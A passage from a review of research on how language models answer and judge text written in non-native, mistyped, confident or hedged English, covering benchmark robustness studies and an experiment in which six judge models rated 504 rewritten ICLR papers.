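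The models' high ratings may sometimes be right. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing other research on the same subject, and some of these findings do hold widely. But ChatGPT-5 also favoured broad wording when asked how to report a single statistically significant finding. It chose the bare generic in 52% of runs, compared with 6% of the people who gave a preference.

Experts from other fields rated the generics much as laypeople did. This suggests that the specialists' caution came more from knowing the field than from general scientific training, although the two groups of other experts had only about 20 people each. Peters and colleagues did not compare native with non-native readers, and none of their sentences imitated learners' English. Their results are relevant because errors with articles and tense can produce the kinds of sentence they tested.

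### Real and synthetic non-native English

One way to study non-native wording is to ask non-native speakers to write. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected 12,519 prompts from 124 people for tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions, rating product reviews and paraphrasing. They ran the prompts through five models of the time, including GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models. On tasks with a definite right answer, GPT-4o was correct for 94% of native writers' prompts and 93% of non-native writers'. The gap was no more than about one percentage point for any of the five. (Telling the models whether the writer was a native speaker had a much larger effect on one of them.)

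On other tasks, non-native writers did better. GPT-4o recovered the intended star rating from 84% of their product reviews and 77% of native writers' reviews, and it overestimated the rating more often for native writers. Non-native writers also had a small advantage when the models had to produce text. In the paraphrasing task, they tended to stay closer to the original sentence than native writers did. This helped because answers scored higher when they resembled the model's answer to the original prompt.

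Most of these writers rated their own English at C1 or C2, the top two levels of the CEFR scale, so we can infer little from the small gaps about people with weaker English. The paraphrasing result also shows that two groups of writers can differ in what they say as well as how they say it.

Synthetic non-native English avoids the second problem by rewording the same text. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely applicable tool for this, with rules for both proficiency and first language. The proficiency rules come from a catalogue that lists 1,222 grammatical abilities and the CEFR level at which learners show each one. To lower a sentence to level A, the tool removes structures that belong to levels B and C. The first-language rules come from essays by learners from ten first-language backgrounds. Lee and colleagues ran a grammar checker over the essays and compared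 writers at the same level, so that a feature typical of all beginners would not count as typical of Turkish speakers, for example. This left about ten features per language and level.

A language model then rewrites the text. It replaces difficult words first, then applies the grammar rules one at a time. After each change, a second model compares the new sentence with the original, and the tool discards the change if the meaning appears to differ.

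The altered sentences can be hard to read. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, two rules turn "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert". The instructions for rewriting the non-native papers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, however, required fully grammatical English without spelling mistakes. A result for one kind of "non-native English" may therefore not apply to the other.

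People reviewed a sample of the changes that the automatic check on meaning had accepted and found that about one in six had altered the meaning. In a separate test of six rewriting models, raters judged that 133 of 150 outputs kept the original meaning.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (ESL stands for English as a second language), used the same tool at level A and got a worse result. Their raters checked 360 complete prompts, and only 60% to 73% kept both their overall meaning and their key information, depending on the first-language setting. The stricter standard probably explains part of the difference, and small changes can also add up over a whole prompt.

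A model may fail a question because rewording has removed information needed to answer it. This seems to have happened in Lee and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Seven models scored between 91% and 96% on the original problems, but fell to between 72% and 77% on average at level A. They ranged from GPT-4o-mini to the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which should have coped better if poor grammar were the only problem. If around a fifth of the problems had lost a number or comparison needed for the solution, that would have limited all seven models to roughly the same score.

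School science questions showed a smaller loss. On the ARC question set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 97.5% to about 88% at level A and was no higher at level B. Native regional dialects, such as Scottish and Irish English, lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. Wording based on French and Italian generally lowered it the least, and wording based on Arabic and Turkish the most. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because models are trained on less text from Arabic and Turkish speakers, but the rules for each language could also damage the questions to different degrees.

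### Answering questions in non-native English

Liu and colleagues examined whether separate tests of non-native grammar and typing errors could predict what happens when both occur together. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on six benchmarks, presenting each prompt in standard English, in ESL-style English, with typing errors, and with both. The ESL-style versions used eight first-language settings: Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They introduced typing errors at three rates, the highest of which was deliberately severe.

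To compare the combined loss with the separate ones, Liu and colleagues calculate an interaction score:

δ = (Δ_ESL + Δ_typo) − Δ_combined

Each Δ is the drop from the score in standard English. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-5.2 lost 19.6 points to ESL-style wording (averaged over the eight settings), 5.8 to severe typing errors and 26.6 to both together, so δ is 19.6 + 5.8 − 26.6, or −1.2 points. A δ of zero means the combined loss equals the sum of the two separate losses. A negative δ means the combination did more harm than that sum, and a positive δ means it did less.

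The table gives GPT-5.2's scores on four of the benchmarks, with δ averaged over all four models and all three rates of typing errors.

| Benchmark | Standard English | ESL-style | Severe typing errors | Average δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: mathematics problems solved (%) | 96.8 | 77.2 | 91.0 | +0.1 |
| IFEval: checkable instructions followed (%) | 78.4 | 64.3 | 52.9 | +1.0 |
| AlpacaFarm: preferred to a fixed answer (%) | 92.2 | 85.8 | 91.4 | −1.8 |
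| MT-Bench: quality of conversation (0 to 5) | 4.40 | 3.93 | 4.18 | −0.03 |

The other two benchmarks are multiple-choice. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, had smaller losses than GSM8K, and its δ averaged +0.9 points. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, so it is the closest of the six to judging facts from memory. Accuracy fell with either kind of change and was generally lowest with both. On MMLU, δ was close to zero for GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-7B, +1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and +11.2 for LLaMA-3-8B.

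LLaMA could have got its large positive score even if it handled the combination badly. If the grammar already makes a model answer a question wrong, a typing error can't lower its score on that question any further, and scores on multiple-choice questions seldom fall far below chance. Either change alone can bring a weak model's score down to that level.

Damage to the questions probably explains much of the loss on GSM8K here too. ESL-style wording lowered each model's score by 19 to 22 points on average, even though their scores in standard English ranged from 77% to 97%. The results for typing errors complicate this explanation. Raters found the core content intact in only 63% of severely mistyped prompts across the six benchmarks, yet GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the mistyped mathematics problems. Models can apparently recover many misspelled words that people count as lost. A missing word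 in a comparison may be harder to restore, because several words could fit.

The effect of wording also depends on the model and on how the benchmark is scored. ESL-style English cost GPT-5.2 14.1 points on IFEval but DeepSeek-V3.2 only 0.6. Typing errors hurt all four models more on that benchmark than ESL-style English did, possibly because they altered keywords used in the automatic checks. Judge models score MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, which adds another source of error. People reviewed 96 of the AlpacaFarm comparisons, and the kappa between their preferences and the judge's was 0.53.

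#### Easy and hard science questions

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite test questions in regional and ethnic varieties of English, which are not learner English but share some of its features. The questions came from SciQ, a set of fairly easy science exam questions, and from the harder MMLU. The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, all small or old by the standards of late 2026.

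The rules for Singaporean English changed almost every question, so they allow the fairest comparison. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 1.6 points on SciQ, from 97.7% to 96.1%, and by 2.8 on MMLU, from 71.5% to 68.7%. Mistral 7B lost 1.9 and 2.8 points. Gemma 2B lost 2.6 points on SciQ and none on MMLU, where its original accuracy of only 34% left little room for a decline.

Pan and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o-mini got 11.2% of the MMLU questions it had answered correctly in standard English wrong in the Singaporean version, compared with 2.6% on SciQ. But this count leaves out questions that went from wrong to right. The 11.2% amounts to about 8 percentage points of total accuracy, and the net loss was only 2.8, so the model must have gained about 5 points on other questions. Rewording therefore made its answers to hard questions much less stable but only slightly less accurate overall.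 That instability affects a user who asks about a single claim, because gains on other questions don't help them.

Some grammatical changes lowered accuracy much more than others. Moving a prepositional phrase to the start of the sentence lowered accuracy in all three models, as did using "it" for "there" (as in "it is a gas that…"). The change to "it" accounted for at least 45% of the total accuracy lost to dialect on the questions it affected. Dropping "the" rarely made a difference.

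#### Which parts of fluency matter

Fluency includes spelling, grammar, vocabulary, organisation and how fully a writer develops an idea. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to separate these with a dataset called FABLE. They took real writing tasks that Chinese speakers had given to chatbots, and had a model translate each request into English at different levels of skill. Five aspects of the English could each range from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). Thirty-four open models answered 5,000 of the prompts, and a judge model scored the answers out of five, with a good translation of the request for reference.

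Less fluent prompts received worse answers. For each aspect of fluency kept in the analysis, a one-level improvement was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality. For comparison, a tenfold increase in the size of the answering model was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, models rarely reproduced a prompt's spelling or grammar errors, but poorly organised prompts with limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. This supports the paper's conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the organisation of ideas. The results for overall answer quality support it less, because the category for spelling, punctuation and formatting was among the strongest influences. In a further comparison of prompts with similar meaning, organisation had almost no effect, and prompts with better grammar tended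 to get slightly worse answers.

The other strong influence was "content", whose lowest level calls for ideas that are vague, off-topic or insufficient. Such a prompt gives the model less information, which is a different problem from poor English. Human raters gave the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so the translations mostly kept the meaning of the requests, but not perfectly.

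#### From answering to judging

These studies mainly test how well models answer questions, not how well they judge claims. Judging also requires understanding the text, so models should make similar misreadings, particularly where the wording obscures a negation, a quantity or a comparison. The size of the accuracy losses will probably differ, though. A poorly worded exam question can obscure the task itself, whereas a judging prompt can give its instructions in standard English and leave only the claim in the writer's own words. Guessing is also right about 50% of the time when the only verdicts are true and false and half the claims are true, compared with 25% on a question with four options.

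A more basic difference is that an exam question normally has the same right answer however someone words it. Pan and colleagues found that models lose almost no accuracy when an exam question is missing a "the". But in a scientific claim, the same omission may turn a result about one group of patients into a claim about all patients.

### Checking a reworded claim against a table or figure

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested verdicts directly by asking eleven open models whether an image of a table or figure supported or refuted a claim from a scientific paper. The largest model had 38 billion parameters, so all eleven were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each claim appeared once with its real evidence and once with an altered image that contradicted it, so the models could not tell correct claims from wrong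 ones by their style.

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the claims in five ways. It corrected the grammar, improved the fluency, matched the style of a particular conference, made the claim more convincing to reviewers, or made it more cautious. In two further versions it inserted only one word, either a hedge such as "approximately" or a promotional word such as "noteworthy". Each judge assessed every version ten times.

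Rewriting the claims had little effect on accuracy. Under the strictest measure, which requires the right verdict on both images, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 61.7% with the original claims and between 57.7% and 61.9% with the rewritten ones. Cautious wording produced the clearest exceptions, lowering Gemma 4 31B from 61.0% to 55.7% and InternVL3-8B from 20.8% to 13.5%.

The share of runs in which a judge answered "support" changed more consistently. The table gives the average change across the eleven models, in percentage points.

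| Change to the claim | With supporting evidence | With contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected grammar | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| More convincing to reviewers | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| More cautious | +4.2 | +5.9 |
| One hedge inserted | +1.4 | +2.5 |

Cautious wording raised support for contradicted claims in all eleven models. A careful reader would also be somewhat more accepting of cautiously worded claims, because "dramatically better" needs stronger evidence than "considerably better", and "roughly 30%" is compatible with more results than "30%". Wu and colleagues therefore removed the rewrites with a hedge just before a number, unit or comparison, which were about a quarter of the cautious ones. Without them, support for contradicted claims still rose by 4.4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 4.5 before.

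That result makes a pure effect of style more likely but does not establish one. Four people rated a sample of the remaining cautious rewrites, and in 22% of their judgments the meaning had changed. Their standards were very different. One rater reported a change in about 5% of the claims they read, and another in about 33%. The guidelines also counted "arguably outperforms" as equivalent to "consistently outperforms", though some readers would disagree.

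Hedges had the opposite effect on the ratings that Peters and colleagues collected, where hedged findings scored 0.14 points lower for credibility than generics. The effects differ because the tasks differ. A rater who sees no evidence can take "might" as a sign that the finding is weak, whereas a hedged claim is easier to support when the rater has a table to check it against. Leaving out a hedge, or adding too many, could therefore help a writer in one kind of assessment and hurt them in the other.

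A few words can change a model's verdict on a claim. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a paper reported "more bacterial categories in clinical samples than cultures by media". The comparison was awkwardly worded, but the accompanying table or figure supported it. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected the claim in all ten runs. The cautious rewrite added "suggested" and also made clear that the comparison was with bacteria "identified through culture media". The model accepted this version in nine of ten runs. The clearer comparison probably mattered more than the hedge, which would mean the model had misread a correct claim.

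In the other example, a paper said that a model "excelled" in writing, and the rewrite for reviewers changed this to "attains peak performance". The number of runs that judged the claim supported fell from nine to none. The answer key still lists the claim as supported, so the new verdict counts as an error. But "peak performance" could mean that no other model did better, which is a stronger claim, so rejecting it may have been reasonable.

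Changes this large were unusual. The judges usually gave the same answer in nearly all ten runs, so a shift of a few points seldom altered the majority verdict. Depending on the model and the evidence, majority verdicts changed for 3% to 12% of claims after grammar correction and for 4% to 16% after cautious rewriting. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed even if the judges had assessed the original wording ten more times. Wu and colleagues expect wording to matter more for difficult claims, where the runs are more evenly split.

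Of these rewrites, grammar correction comes closest to testing non-native wording, and its small effect is mildly reassuring for writers who wonder whether to have a correct claim polished. But the claims came from published papers, and some may already have been edited with a language model, so there was often little to correct. None of the rewrites aimed to make the English less proficient, as the level A rules do.

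## The same paper in native, non-native, confident and hedged English

A paper is much longer than a single claim, so small habits of wording can add up. Human reviewers may react to them too. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment on this. They prepared two versions of each of four short abstracts about speech and language research. One version followed the conventions of academic English. For the other, a native Chinese speaker translated the abstract into Chinese, a second translated it back, and the researchers edited the result so that it kept the same content but clearly broke those conventions. One altered sentence mentions "development of the tone in bilingual child". The researchers deliberately made this English worse than most non-native scholars write.

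Scholars rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale, without any information about the writer. The non-standard versions got lower ratings (b = −1.34, p = 0.048). Because b is a change in log odds, their odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about a quarter of the standard version's (e^−1.34 ≈ 0.26). That would be a large penalty, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 0.07 times the standard version's odds to almost the same odds.

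An error in the survey also meant that half the participants saw all four abstracts in standard English, so only two abstracts appeared in both versions. Of the 96 people who could see the abstracts, 37 rated all four, 16 rated some and 43 rated none. Among the 37, the effect was smaller and no longer significant (b = −0.94, p = 0.18). It was smaller still when the analysis covered only the two abstracts with both versions (b = −0.72, p = 0.21), and only one of those two showed a clear drop.

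Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results preliminary and statistically inconclusive, and say they did not check whether readers understood both versions equally well. Human reviewers may well penalise non-standard English, but this experiment doesn't show by how much. Judge models are easier to study because researchers can run them on several versions of hundreds of papers without losing participants.

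### Rewriting 504 papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues selected 504 papers submitted to the 2026 round of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 subject areas. They removed author names and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite every paper in four ways: as a native speaker might write it, as a non-native speaker might, with more confidence, and with more caution.

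The instructions list specific features from linguistic research, because a bare request for "non-native English" might have produced a caricature. The native version should have a slightly wider range of words, sentence structures and expressions of certainty than the non-native one. The confident version should have fewer hedges and more boosters (words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates"), and the hedged version should have the reverse. All four versions must keep every result, number, citation and technical term, and stay roughly the same length.

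The table describes the versions. Lexical diversity is a standard measure of how varied the vocabulary is. AlignScore is an automatic measure of whether two texts agree on the facts, and its maximum score is 1.

| Version | Lexical diversity | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | Sentences identical to the original | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | | |
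| Native | 63.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 57.1% | 0.963 |
| Non-native | 58.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 66.9% | 0.982 |
| Confident | 60.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 80.2% | 0.965 |
| Hedged | 62.9 | 13.6 | 0.7 | 71.9% | 0.895 |

The confident version has 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words, about half the original rate, while the hedged version has nine times the original rate.

The researchers also compared the meaning and vocabulary of each version with the original, and both measures were above 0.99. Averages will be high when most sentences haven't changed, so they could hide a few altered claims. All the checks were automatic. The hedged version had the lowest AlignScore, which rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters before comparing the texts. That was still the lowest of the four scores, so hedge words may not explain the whole difference.

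Six judge models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. They were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 VL 235B and GLM 4.7. The researchers chose models whose training data ended before 2026, so that none could have learned which papers the conference accepted. The results may not hold for newer models.

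### Which version scored higher

The table gives the share of papers for which each version got the higher rating. For the remaining papers, the versions tied. Each ratio is the first share divided by the second, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Judge | Native higher | Non-native higher | Ratio | Confident higher | Hedged higher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 1.3 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 |
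| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 0.9 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 1.0 | 36% | 27% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 19% | 1.2 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19% | 17% | 1.1 | 36% | 10% | 3.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% | 34% | 1.1 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 |

A sign test shows whether chance alone could easily produce such a split. Take Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the weakest preference for confident wording. It rated the confident version higher for about 181 papers and the hedged version higher for about 136. The test leaves out the 187 ties, because they favour neither version, and 317 papers remain. If wording made no difference, each of these would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the confident version would win 158.5 times on average. The standard deviation of the number of wins is

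√317 / 2 ≈ 8.9

The number, 181, is 22.5 above the average, or about 2.5 standard deviations. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 1% of the time, which agrees with the p-value of 0.01 that Macharla Vasu and colleagues report. For the other five judges, the preference for confident wording had a p-value below 0.001.

No judge significantly preferred native or non-native wording, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.78. Gemini's split between the two was about 166 to 161, which is 0.3 standard deviations from an even split.

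The sign test ignores how large the differences are. Each judge's average ratings for native and non-native wording differed by at most about 0.1 points. On average, GPT-5.5 rated confident wording 0.14 points higher than hedged wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it 0.41 points higher, and GLM 4.7 rated it 0.78 points higher. The gaps for the other three judges were between those of GPT-5.5 and GLM 4.7.

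### Decision flips

A small difference in rating matters if it moves a paper across the acceptance line. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set that line at 4.5 and counted decision flips, where a judge would accept one version of a paper and reject the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of papers and only the hedged version for 2.8%. Its acceptance rate would therefore be 18.2 percentage points higher if every paper used the confident version instead of the hedged one.

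A judge's decision can change between two versions of a paper even when the judge has no overall preference for either style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the native version of 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version of 8.5%, so its decision changed for 16% of papers, but its acceptance rates differed by only one point. Much of this is probably random variation, since each version had only one review. The difference between the two directions is therefore a better measure of preference than the total. Gemini 3.5 Flash's decision changed in favour of confident wording for 15.1% of papers and in favour of hedged wording for 10.1%, a total of 25.2% but a net difference of only 5 points.

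Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed a decision, because they rated nearly every paper well above 4.5. Their stable decisions are therefore not evidence that wording had no effect. Their ratings still varied with how confident the wording was, as the ratios of 6.0 and 3.7 show, so high ratings alone can't explain why the two models showed no clear preference for native wording.

The result for GPT-5.5 is less clear. It accepted only the native version of about 31 papers (6.2%) and only the non-native version of about 15 (3.0%). A sign test on this split gives a p-value of about 0.03. With six judges, one split this uneven could easily be chance, but it is a reason to look more closely at GPT-5.5 before concluding that it has no preference.

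### Could the experiment have missed a preference for native English?

The judges might have shown no preference between the native and non-native versions because the two were too similar, with at least 57% of the sentences in each identical to the original. But the confident and hedged versions had even more unchanged sentences, and every judge distinguished between those. The number of unchanged sentences therefore doesn't explain the result by itself, though the changes to vocabulary and sentence structure could still have been too slight.

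To test this, Macharla Vasu and colleagues deliberately biased the judges by telling them to place substantial weight on linguistic style and to treat sophisticated, persuasive writing as a sign of good work. The instructions didn't mention native speakers. On 126 papers, GPT-5.5 now preferred native wording 6.8 times as often as non-native wording. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for Gemma 3 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. So these four could tell the versions apart, and the experiment could detect a strong bias.

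The test didn't work for the other two judges. Qwen3 VL's ratio of 1.7 was not significant, and GLM 4.7's remained at 1.0. However, both had given native wording higher marks for clarity in the main experiment, as had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so every judge responded to the difference in wording in at least one of the two tests. It is also reassuring that these judges mostly kept the wording from affecting their marks for soundness, significance and evidence.

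A weak preference is harder to rule out. The true ratio could plausibly be from about 0.9 to 1.7, based on GPT-5.5's results in the main test. Repeating each review several times would reduce random variation and narrow that range.

The native versions had 2.3 hedges per 1,000 words and the non-native versions 1.5, because the instructions specified a wider range of such expressions for native English. If judges give hedged text lower scores, this difference could have hidden an advantage for native wording, but the effect is probably tiny. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a version with 12.8 more hedges per 1,000 words (and fewer boosters) 0.41 points lower. If the penalty grows in proportion, 0.8 more hedges per 1,000 words would lower the score by about 0.03 points.

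To help check this, the researchers had 126 papers rewritten in all four combinations of native or non-native and confident or hedged English. The instructions left out the rule about the range of hedges, so the native versions no longer had to contain more of them. Native wording did better in nine of the twelve comparisons that held confidence fixed, and the median ratio was about 1.3, compared with 1.1 in the main test. This increase would be expected if hedges had hidden a slight preference for native wording, but it could also be chance, because the experiment used only a quarter of the papers.

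Only one of the twelve comparisons was significant, and it again involved GPT-5.5. When both versions were confident, GPT-5.5 rated the native version higher for about 17 papers and the non-native version higher for about 5 (p = 0.017). Twelve tests will often produce one such result by chance. Still, if any of the six judges slightly prefers native wording, it is most likely GPT-5.5.

None of these checks covers English with errors, because the rewriting instructions ruled errors out. Real native and non-native writing can differ more than these rewrites did. In *Addressing Linguistic Bias through a Contrastive Analysis of Academic Writing*, Ridley, Wu and colleagues compared the word forms, links between sentences, vocabulary and sentence structure in abstracts by writers from different language backgrounds. The ICLR result gives little reassurance to a student who drops articles or puts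 verbs in the wrong tense. The abstracts in the human experiment had such errors, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Hedges matter more than boosters

Among the combined versions, all six judges rated the confident non-native version of a paper above the hedged native version more often than the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident non-native version higher for 24% of papers and the hedged native version higher for 4%. The difference was significant for four judges, but not for Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.5, which was almost evenly split.

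The confident and hedged versions differ in both hedges and boosters. To separate their effects, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used software to add or remove one kind of word at a time in all 504 papers. The table shows the share of papers whose edited version scored higher, then the share whose unedited version did.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
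| Add hedges to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Add boosters to the hedged version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Adding hedges lowered ratings from all three judges. Removing boosters had a significant effect only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More surprisingly, adding boosters to the hedged version also lowered ratings from all three (last row), perhaps because a sentence that combines "clearly" with "may" can sound contradictory.

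The editing method might also explain this result. The software inserted words according to fixed rules, which can produce clumsy sentences, and the judges may have given lower scores because of them. If so, clumsy sentences could also account for some of the apparent penalty for adding hedges. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because the hedged versions in the main experiment also scored worse, and Claude Opus 5 wrote those versions and could fit each hedge into its sentence.

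Hedged versions scored below the original papers with all six judges. Confident versions scored above the originals only with GPT-5.5 (3.62 against 3.55) and Gemma 3 (7.24 against 7.12), and below them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding confident wording to an ordinary paper therefore doesn't reliably raise its score. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 on 100 papers from the previous year's conference. Cautious wording lowered scores by 0.52 and 0.26 points respectively, and bold wording did not raise them.

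The comparison with the originals is flawed, however, because the rewriting itself seems to have lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings. It gave the originals 5.29 on average but all four kinds of rewrite only about 4.5 to 4.7. One possible cause is an instruction to delete every mention of an appendix, which may have made the rewritten papers look less thorough. Comparisons between two rewrites avoid this problem because both followed the same instruction.

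Every judge preferred confident wording among both accepted and rejected papers, and the preference was significant in 11 of the 12 cases. It also held when the reviewing instructions changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred confident wording 9.0 times as often as hedged wording under the standard prompt on 126 papers, and 8.8 and 7.4 times as often under two shorter prompts.

### How second-language writers hedge

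Judges that mark down hedging could indirectly disadvantage non-native writers if those writers hedge more than native writers do, but the best-known comparison found that they hedge less. Hyland and Milton (1997), in *Qualification and Certainty in L1 and L2 Students' Writing*, studied exam essays by 900 Cantonese-speaking school leavers and 770 British students of similar age. The Cantonese speakers used a narrower range of expressions, made firmer claims and had more trouble conveying a precise degree of certainty.

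Vandenhoek (2018), in *Epistemic Markers in NS and NNS Academic Writing*, reports that Cantonese speakers and British students used hedges and boosters at almost the same combined rate (1.83 and 1.82 per 100 words), but the Cantonese speakers used 60% more expressions of certainty. On this evidence, a judge that penalises hedges would slightly favour the non-native group.

Other groups of students show different patterns. In a study that Vandenhoek reviews, British 16-year-olds used twice as many expressions of certainty as Eritrean university students. In another, Chinese learners used fewer boosters than native writers. Differences may also shrink as writers become more proficient. Vandenhoek compared the same assignment written by 23 native and 9 non-native students at an Irish university. Expressions of certainty made up 31% of the native students' hedges and boosters and 34% of the non-native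 students'. The non-native students all spoke other European languages and wrote good English, so they represent only a small part of the non-native population.

Published research is closer to what judge models review. *Stance expressions in applied linguistics research articles* found more boosters in articles by Indonesian authors and more hedges in articles by native English speakers. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, reviews several similar comparisons. In one field, native English speakers hedged more than Vietnamese authors. In another, Turkish authors and native English speakers differed little overall, but the native speakers used a wider range of hedges.

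These studies give little reason to expect a penalty for hedging to hurt non-native writers as a group. Many non-native writers seem to hedge less than native writers, and the average gaps are mostly small compared with the 12.8 hedges per 1,000 words that separated the confident and hedged papers. Individual writers differ much more. Vandenhoek cites a study of 31 theses by Lithuanian students in which the rate of hedges and boosters ranged from 2.9 to 25 per 1,000 words. A penalty for hedging would affect the most cautious of these students far more than the average non-native writer, and would affect an equally cautious native writer just as much.

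Difficulty with precision might matter more than the number of hedges. A writer who wants to sound moderately certain might put a hedge and a booster in the same sentence, and judges lowered their ratings when the software did something similar. Leaving out a necessary hedge might also produce a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Neither mistake appears in the non-native ICLR versions, because Claude Opus 5 was instructed not to change the strength of any claim.

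### When a hedge is evidence

Marking down a hedged paper is a mistake only if the hedging is unrelated to the quality of the work. Thelwall distinguishes epistemic certainty, how well the evidence supports a claim, from linguistic certainty, how strongly the writer states it. Good authors try to match the two. An author who writes "may" might know about a weakness that the paper barely mentions, and a reviewer could reasonably treat the word as a sign of one.

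In the ICLR experiment, the hedges came from a rewriting model that had no information about the research beyond the text, so they contained no such hint. The judges could not detect this, so their response might be sensible for ordinary papers and still wrong for these.

The rewriting may also have changed some of the claims. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with sentences from their own paper. The original describes a procedure that works "while preserving" the content of a paper, but the hedged version says "while seeking to preserve" it, which describes only an attempt. In another passage, the original says that a rewrite "should preserve" the content, which is a requirement, but the confident version states as fact that it "preserves" the content. A careful reviewer could prefer the confident version because it reports a better result.

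All six judges gave the confident version higher marks for evidence, as they did for soundness and significance, but the marks for evidence are harder to defend. The instructions asked whether the experiments convincingly support the claims. A more cautious claim needs less support, so with the same experiments the hedged version should have scored at least as well. Hedges that cast doubt on whether the researchers carried out a step properly could justify some of the difference, but hedges on the conclusions should have raised the hedged version's marks.

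*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judge models a factual question, the correct answer and another model's answer to grade. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to some of the answers without changing their content. These phrases were irrelevant to the grade because the judge had the correct answer. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without such phrases but only 47.8% with them. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answers were correct.

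Llama-3-8B also became stricter with wrong answers, accepting 53.2% of them without the phrases and 12.8% with them. Youden's J, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, fell from 0.42 to 0.35. So expressions of doubt mostly raised the model's threshold for accepting an answer and only slightly reduced its ability to tell right from wrong. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were less sensitive. But the ICLR results show that much newer models still preferred confident wording.

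Confident wording can be a sign of exaggeration. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, found that claims which went further beyond their evidence contained more words such as "will", "fully" and "exactly", but slightly fewer such as "show" and "demonstrate". A judge that rewards confident wording in general may therefore reward some exaggerated claims.

Counting hedges is also a crude way to measure caution. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found a correlation of only 0.55 between the number of hedges in a sentence and its overall certainty. For example, a call for further research on whether a relationship is causal expresses strong doubt without any of the usual hedge words. So authors can state a limitation plainly instead of attaching "may" to every result, although the ICLR experiment didn't test whether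 judges would treat such statements more favourably.

The right amount of hedging also depends on the section of the paper and on the field. Thelwall had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six, the discussion was more cautious than the abstract and the conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were about equally confident. A judge that sees only the abstract will therefore often get a more confident account than one that reads the whole paper.

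The same model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences, where a proof may leave little to hedge. Biology articles in one study that Vandenhoek cites had about 20 hedges per 1,000 words, while the hedged ICLR papers had 13.6 and the originals 1.5. The comparison is rough because the studies used different word lists to count hedges, but an amount of hedging that seems timid in machine learning might be ordinary in biology. The size of the penalty that judge models apply to hedging in machine-learning papers may therefore be a poor guide to the penalty they would apply in a field where most authors hedge.

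## What models infer about the writer

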